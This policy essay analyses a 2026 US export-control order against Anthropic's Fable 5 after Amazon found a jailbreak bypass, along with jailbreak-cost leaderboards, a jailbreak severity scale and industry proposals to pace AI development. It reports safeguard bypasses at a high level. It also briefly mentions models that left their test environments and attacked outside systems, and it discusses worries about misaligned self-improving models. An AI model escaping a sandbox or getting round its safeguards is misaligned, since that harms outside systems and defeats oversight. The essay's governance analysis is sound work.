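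Accounts of what happened between Amazon's warning and the order are mostly anonymous or second-hand. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the concerns. Axios reports that the administration believed the company had failed to respond seriously. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. These accounts are consistent with each other and would explain why a narrow finding led to such a broad order. Anthropic, however, called the order a misunderstanding.

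### Was the same help available elsewhere?

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had got nothing from Fable 5 that other models could not provide. When it tested this, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that it asked to write the exploit code succeeded, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Five of the eight were Anthropic's own, so some of the help it pointed to came from its own products. But the two OpenAI models and Kimi are enough to support its argument.

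This is the most defensible kind of marginal-risk reasoning, because it concerns a specific result that others can try to reproduce. But if even Haiku 4.5 could complete the task in Amazon's report, the task was too easy to show whether the bypass gave access to anything more. The fear was that people could use Fable 5 to reach Mythos 5's hacking abilities, which were not available elsewhere in June. Mythos 5 had written working exploits for known Firefox flaws about ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

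A better test would apply the technique to problems that only Mythos 5 can solve. As an invented example, suppose Mythos 5 can exploit 70 of 100 difficult flaws and the best rival can exploit 20. If Fable 5 exploited about 20 with the technique, the bypass would have added little to what attackers could already do. If it exploited 60, Anthropic's defence would fail, however many models could repeat the original demonstration. An outsider should choose the flaws, give each model the same number of attempts and test Fable 5 with its original safeguards. The rivals should also have their normal safeguards on, because attackers can't use an ability that a rival blocks effectively.

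Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view supports the defence, but this is Anthropic's summary of it and includes no numbers. If CAISI already held that view of the old safeguards when the order was issued, it is harder to see how its work could have justified the order. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Fable 5 had also shown that other techniques could get further than Amazon's.

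There is better evidence that some rivals had weaker safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, below an estimated $14,000. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. An attacker in July therefore had much cheaper targets than Fable 5. But this supports only half of the "available elsewhere" defence, because jailbreaking a less capable model doesn't give anyone Mythos 5's abilities.

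### Who objected, and why

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Signatories came from companies including Sophos, Adobe, Zoom and Nvidia, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. CyberScoop reports that they described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This went further than Anthropic's own defence, which held that Amazon's finding was unremarkable but that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5, if true, gave the government more reason to worry about a bypass, whereas the order protected very little if the signatories were right.

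Moussouris also argued that export controls could not restrict foreign and open-weight models, many of which would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. Her warning was at least partly right, since in August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which had many of the skills of the earlier Mythos Preview. While the controls lasted, they also kept Mythos 5 from the partners who had been using it to repair software.

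Some critics suspected a political motive because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He called it "simply cartoonish" either way, because the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes people who blamed Anthropic for the order. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually.

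The evidence of a political motive is circumstantial. The order gave no reasons, did not cover GPT-5.5 and applied to one company, which was already in conflict with the administration. But the government withdrew the order after 18 days of technical talks, and it also asked OpenAI, which was not part of the Pentagon dispute, to restrict a model.

The objection to how the government acted is stronger, because it holds whether or not Fable 5 was dangerous. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Members of Congress had raised similar concerns in a June 18 letter, reproduced in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export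 Administration Regulations* (2026). Other developers could not tell from the order how serious a jailbreak had to be before they lost the right to sell a model. When pressed for clearer rules, Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also produces more false positives. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defenders, and users complained about the new restrictions within days, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

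The classifier probably did little to reduce misuse, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same exploit in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests were right, Anthropic accepted more false positives mainly to satisfy the government.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before a broad release. It would tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had already tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before launch, but this did not prevent the order. The promise to share jailbreaks quickly addresses the June dispute more directly, because officials would hear about a finding from the developer and could discuss it before acting.

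In July, Anthropic published a detailed draft of the shared scale for jailbreak severity. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers determine a jailbreak's level by adding up its scores on the four criteria. They can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

The criterion that compares a jailbreak with existing tools matters most, because a jailbreak that helps an attacker no more than those tools do scores 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell when no other tool could would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would also score 0 if Anthropic's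 account of it is correct. The scale therefore assumes that Anthropic's argument against the order is valid, but a government concerned about total risk need not accept that argument.

### What became of the promises by December

Anthropic made the most visible progress in reducing false positives. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 60% fewer in cyber security. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. It had already expected Fable 5.1 to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, so the extra ones from the June classifier had probably disappeared by the time Fable 5.1 came out.

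The severity scale gained wider support in November, when the Frontier Model Forum put forward a jailbreak rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws (Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It was still a proposal at that point. Anthropic had also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* praises the channel because researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement, may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers affected by the same jailbreak. But the channel doesn't pay researchers and excludes jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons.

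The promise of early government access is harder to judge because the White House keeps its review framework private. Outsiders cannot tell what access the government gets or what happens when it objects. Anthropic also wanted regulation to apply the same rules to every frontier developer, but Congress had not passed any by early December.

### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day that Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company showed the government its plans and the model's abilities before the announcement. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave access to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach its Critical threshold for cyber security. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack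 by itself. It was, however, competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

OpenAI cooperated but did not want this kind of review to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from groups including cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wider release while the government worked out a repeatable process. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on July 8 that the public would get the models the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

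The shutdown of Fable 5 was probably one reason OpenAI agreed. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes the GPT-5.6 limits as a consequence of the government's action against Anthropic. But an executive order of June 2 had already called for a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release, so officials might have asked OpenAI for a preview anyway. After June 12, OpenAI had much more reason to agree. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

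A restricted preview harms a developer much less than a recall does. OpenAI made new customers wait 13 days, but they could use GPT-5.5 in the meantime. Anthropic took a working product away from existing customers for more than 18 days without warning, and those who had built it into their own software had to switch to another model overnight.

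## Can developers slow down together, and what rules do they ask for?

A developer that slows down alone falls behind and loses customers to rivals that don't. If a law slows every frontier developer equally, their relative positions stay roughly the same, so a cautious company may want rules that it would hesitate to follow by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

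Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows invented figures for one developer's profit, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of accidents.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 30 | 0 |
| Developer races | 40 | 10 |

Racing earns the developer $10 billion more in both columns. Its rival faces the same choice, so both race and earn $10 billion each instead of $30 billion. A law can change this if the expected fine for racing is more than $10 billion. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch half of the violations, the fine has to exceed $20 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be too small to change either company's choice. The law also has to apply to both companies, because a developer that slows down while a foreign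 rival races earns nothing.

### From transparency to a power to block releases

Anthropic supported the state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), it wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and proposed a stricter federal law. Developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. They would publish the results, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review. They would also have to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff.

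The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they could match what a company gains by breaking the rules.

The law would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded companies that have not yet earned much, which California's law does not.

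Anthropic also wanted safeguards against misuse of the blocking power and suggested lawmakers could start with a lighter approach. The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 that same month showed why these safeguards matter.

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The comparison helps explain the move beyond transparency. If passing a law takes longer than building a new model, lawmakers may learn of a danger from published test results but be unable to act in time. An agency that already has the power to block a release can act at once.

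In early June, Anthropic had also written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies alone, must ultimately set the rules. The two positions are compatible, since no company could set up what Anthropic was asking for by itself. Scientific American reports that Anthropic loosely modeled its proposal on arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and that it wanted the leading developers to take part and prove that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. Anthropic's later delays are some evidence against his view, although they have been short.

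### The workers' petition and Amodei's plan

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wanted government support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They were especially worried about misaligned models combined with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors. A flaw in a model's goals may show up only once the model has more autonomy, and by then the model may have helped build its successor.

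The petition asks for the ability to slow down, which people can support without wanting to slow down now. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI said the industry had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Amodei adopted the petition's phrase for his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and because models had left their test environments that summer and attacked outside systems. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes an extra year or two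 of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
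3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping their export controls.

The third step gives China less reason to trust the United States, because it aims to restrict China's access to technology. But the controls also protect the American lead, and a country with a lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit what either of them builds.

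### What Anthropic has done and what it only proposes

The November essay turns the plan into five principles for a federal law. The table compares them with Anthropic's practice, using the summaries in Parekh's *AI* (2026) and Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
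| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | It publishes regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and internal training | Outsiders review its work but cannot block a release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside every frontier developer | METR has worked inside the company since October |
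| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help improve the next one | It is trying a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have also improved | It has delayed some training and releases by its own decision |

The largest difference, shown in the second row, is that an outsider could stop Anthropic under the proposed law, whereas today its own leaders decide whether to stop. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

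Some of those steps take resources away from improving models. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the total doesn't show how many were serious.

### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

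Six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices in October. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

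The terms for reviewers used to be worse. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, which they wrote for METR, though it removed nothing. Under the new arrangement METR knew much more, but readers had to take more on trust because of Anthropic's redactions in November.

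METR could at least describe what kinds of evidence were missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it. Even an evaluator with an employee's access may therefore be unable to determine how fast a company is progressing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

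Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf rejects the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. His objection applies to the current arrangement, in which METR can embarrass Anthropic but not punish it. It applies much less to the November proposal, which would combine the evaluators with a legal power to block models.

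### How much a two-week wait would slow progress

Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during its 14-day wait. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, interprets the difference as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep up. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

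At today's pace, the wait slows research only a little. Suppose a developer builds a new model every 120 days. Each new model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous model makes it 1.7 times as fast. Without a wait, the developer would complete 240 days' worth of unaided research in 120 days. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about 236 days' worth, a loss of less than 2%, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to 213, a loss of about 11%. Both losses are modest because the developer can keep using the older model during the wait.

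The wait would matter much more if AI could build its successors in days. A company that waits 14 days after each model can use at most 26 new generations a year to improve the next, and one that waits 90 days can use about four. The 14-day rule would therefore slow a runaway process but still allow very fast progress. The rule also depends on Anthropic's judgement of which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety work.

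### Limit the computing or wait for the safeguards?

A slowdown could limit the inputs to research, or it could make developers pause until their safeguards catch up. The simplest limit on inputs is a cap on the computing power a company uses to improve its models, with the rest going to customers or safety research. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift more of its computing from research to inference, or running finished models for users. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game.

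For example, a company could label an experiment as product development. It could also make up for lost computing with better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company that gives up half its research computing would return to its old effective level in less than eight months. It would actually take longer, since finding better algorithms also requires experiments.

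Amodei's fifth principle instead ties pauses to safeguards. His September essay similarly defines pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models and having outsiders confirm it. This approach addresses the danger directly, and a company that improves its safety quickly loses less time. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A computing cap doesn't require that judgement, so officials might find it easier to enforce, though it is cruder.

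Leicht calls pauses of this kind safety gates and distinguishes them from speed limits, which cap how much progress is allowed in a given time. A speed limit could hold back even a model that passes every safety test, to give society time to adapt. He wants to combine input limits, safety gates and speed limits in sequence. He warns that if nobody works out the details now, a frightened government may shut down a company or ban new models.

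Any speed limit needs a measure of progress, and the companies haven't settled on one. Under its policy, Anthropic looks at how much AI accelerates research, but it and METR struggled to interpret the evidence on that question. OpenAI has introduced a capability measure based on perplexity, and Parekh reports that Amodei credited the company for this. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models score lower. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a speed limit based only on it could miss the kind of progress that worries people most, because a model could become much better at hacking without becoming much better at predicting text.

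### Where the other companies stand

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. When Amodei's September essay came out, Altman agreed in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). The promise went beyond OpenAI's position in June because it committed the company to act before any government required it.

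Elon Musk, who controls xAI, replied, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea within hours, according to Parekh, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so it has a commercial interest in their continued spending.

These endorsements required little commitment. Two days after the essay, President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the premise a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Writing three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since. Several of the companies accepted outside evaluation in the White House accord later that month. A company can also support pacing in principle while advertising AI self-improvement, which a speed limit would restrict. On November 29, a day before Amodei proposed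 such a limit, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in Gemini, according to Constantin.

Zuckerberg's suggestion would be more concrete if Meta carried it out. Leicht adds that cynics think Meta would sacrifice little, because it has been better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs.

### Checking compliance, competition law and outsiders

Each company needs to know that the others have slowed down too. Amodei's main answer is embedded evaluators, who can see things that outsiders cannot, such as whether staff are using a new model during its waiting period. But rivals must trust a summary, and the developer may have removed the details from it. Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up, yet those developers would most want proof. A government inspector with access to several companies could compare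 them without passing secrets between them. The testing and auditing in the November proposal could develop into such a system.

Competition law is another obstacle. If rivals agree to delay their products, customers have less to choose from, and a court may treat the agreement as a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Anthropic could adopt the 14-day wait and embedded evaluators without an agreement, so neither raises this problem, but a joint limit on research computing probably would. Congress could resolve this by imposing the limit itself or by letting companies agree on one under government supervision.

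Foreign developers are the hardest to include in a joint slowdown. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If they worked at half speed for a year while a Chinese rival kept its normal pace, the rival would gain six months and could erase the lead.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American work. If half of it did, and that half slowed to half speed along with American development, China would make nine months' progress in a year instead of twelve, and would gain three months on the Americans instead of six.

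Amodei's other answer is export controls. Mowshowitz supports the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act for this purpose. Restricting chips may slow a rival's next model, but it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. A domestic slowdown is therefore a better response to dangers that only the most advanced models pose than to the hacking skills GLM-5.3 has already made available.

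### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Critics accuse large AI companies of regulatory capture, using safety rules to protect themselves from competition, especially from cheap open-weight models. Anthropic would gain from some of the rules it supports. It has been among the leaders, and a common pace would tend to keep it there. It already pays for risk reports, classifiers and outside evaluators, so new requirements would add less to its costs than to those of a company that has none of these. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, sees commercial reasoning behind the call for a slowdown, since spending billions on a race may not be the best sales pitch.

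Regulation could severely affect open-weight models even if nobody intends it to. A law that blocks dangerous models unless they have reliable safeguards will block the most capable open models first, because users can remove the safeguards from open models. Such a law would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would still benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

During the summer's alarm over GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, technology companies published an open letter urging the government to protect open-weight AI. Anthropic replied that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to The AI Daily Brief. Amodei argued that protectionist bans would do nothing about the scenarios he feared most. These statements answer the claim that Anthropic wants to ban open weights as such, but not the concern that a general safety rule could keep the best open models off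 the market.

Anthropic's proposed law would exempt small companies by applying only above certain thresholds for revenue or research spending. But Lawfare reports that startups dispute that revenue exemptions of this kind spare them higher costs. An exemption could also fail to protect a small company that builds its product on a large developer's free model weights, if the law stopped that developer from publishing them.

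The best evidence against the charge is how much the proposals would restrict Anthropic itself. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", Lotz reports, and he opposes letting companies escape liability just because they complied with safety rules. An incumbent seeking protection would probably want the opposite, a single mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Five months after the government had taken an Anthropic model offline, Amodei also asked for a power to block models. A company might accept such burdens if its rivals would suffer more, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic has no commercial motive, but it does make simple self-protection a less convincing explanation.

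A fairer law would judge open and closed models by the same capability tests and would not restrict open models that fall below the danger threshold. OpenAI took a similar approach with its own gpt-oss-120b. An independent tester would make such a law harder for the leading companies to exploit, because they could not decide which rivals were too dangerous.

Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's best practices inadequate, criticizes the proposals for doing too little. He agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but objects that Amodei asserts without much argument that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a company could pass its audits, wait 90 days after each model and still build something that nobody can control. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing criticism from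 others concerned about AI safety, a community that Anthropic once considered its closest ally.

Both criticisms can be partly right, since the same law could be too strict for open-weight developers and too lenient for the leading closed ones. Exempting more small companies would not address Mowshowitz's criticism. Addressing it would require thresholds that the leading companies might fail and a regulator willing to stop them when they do.
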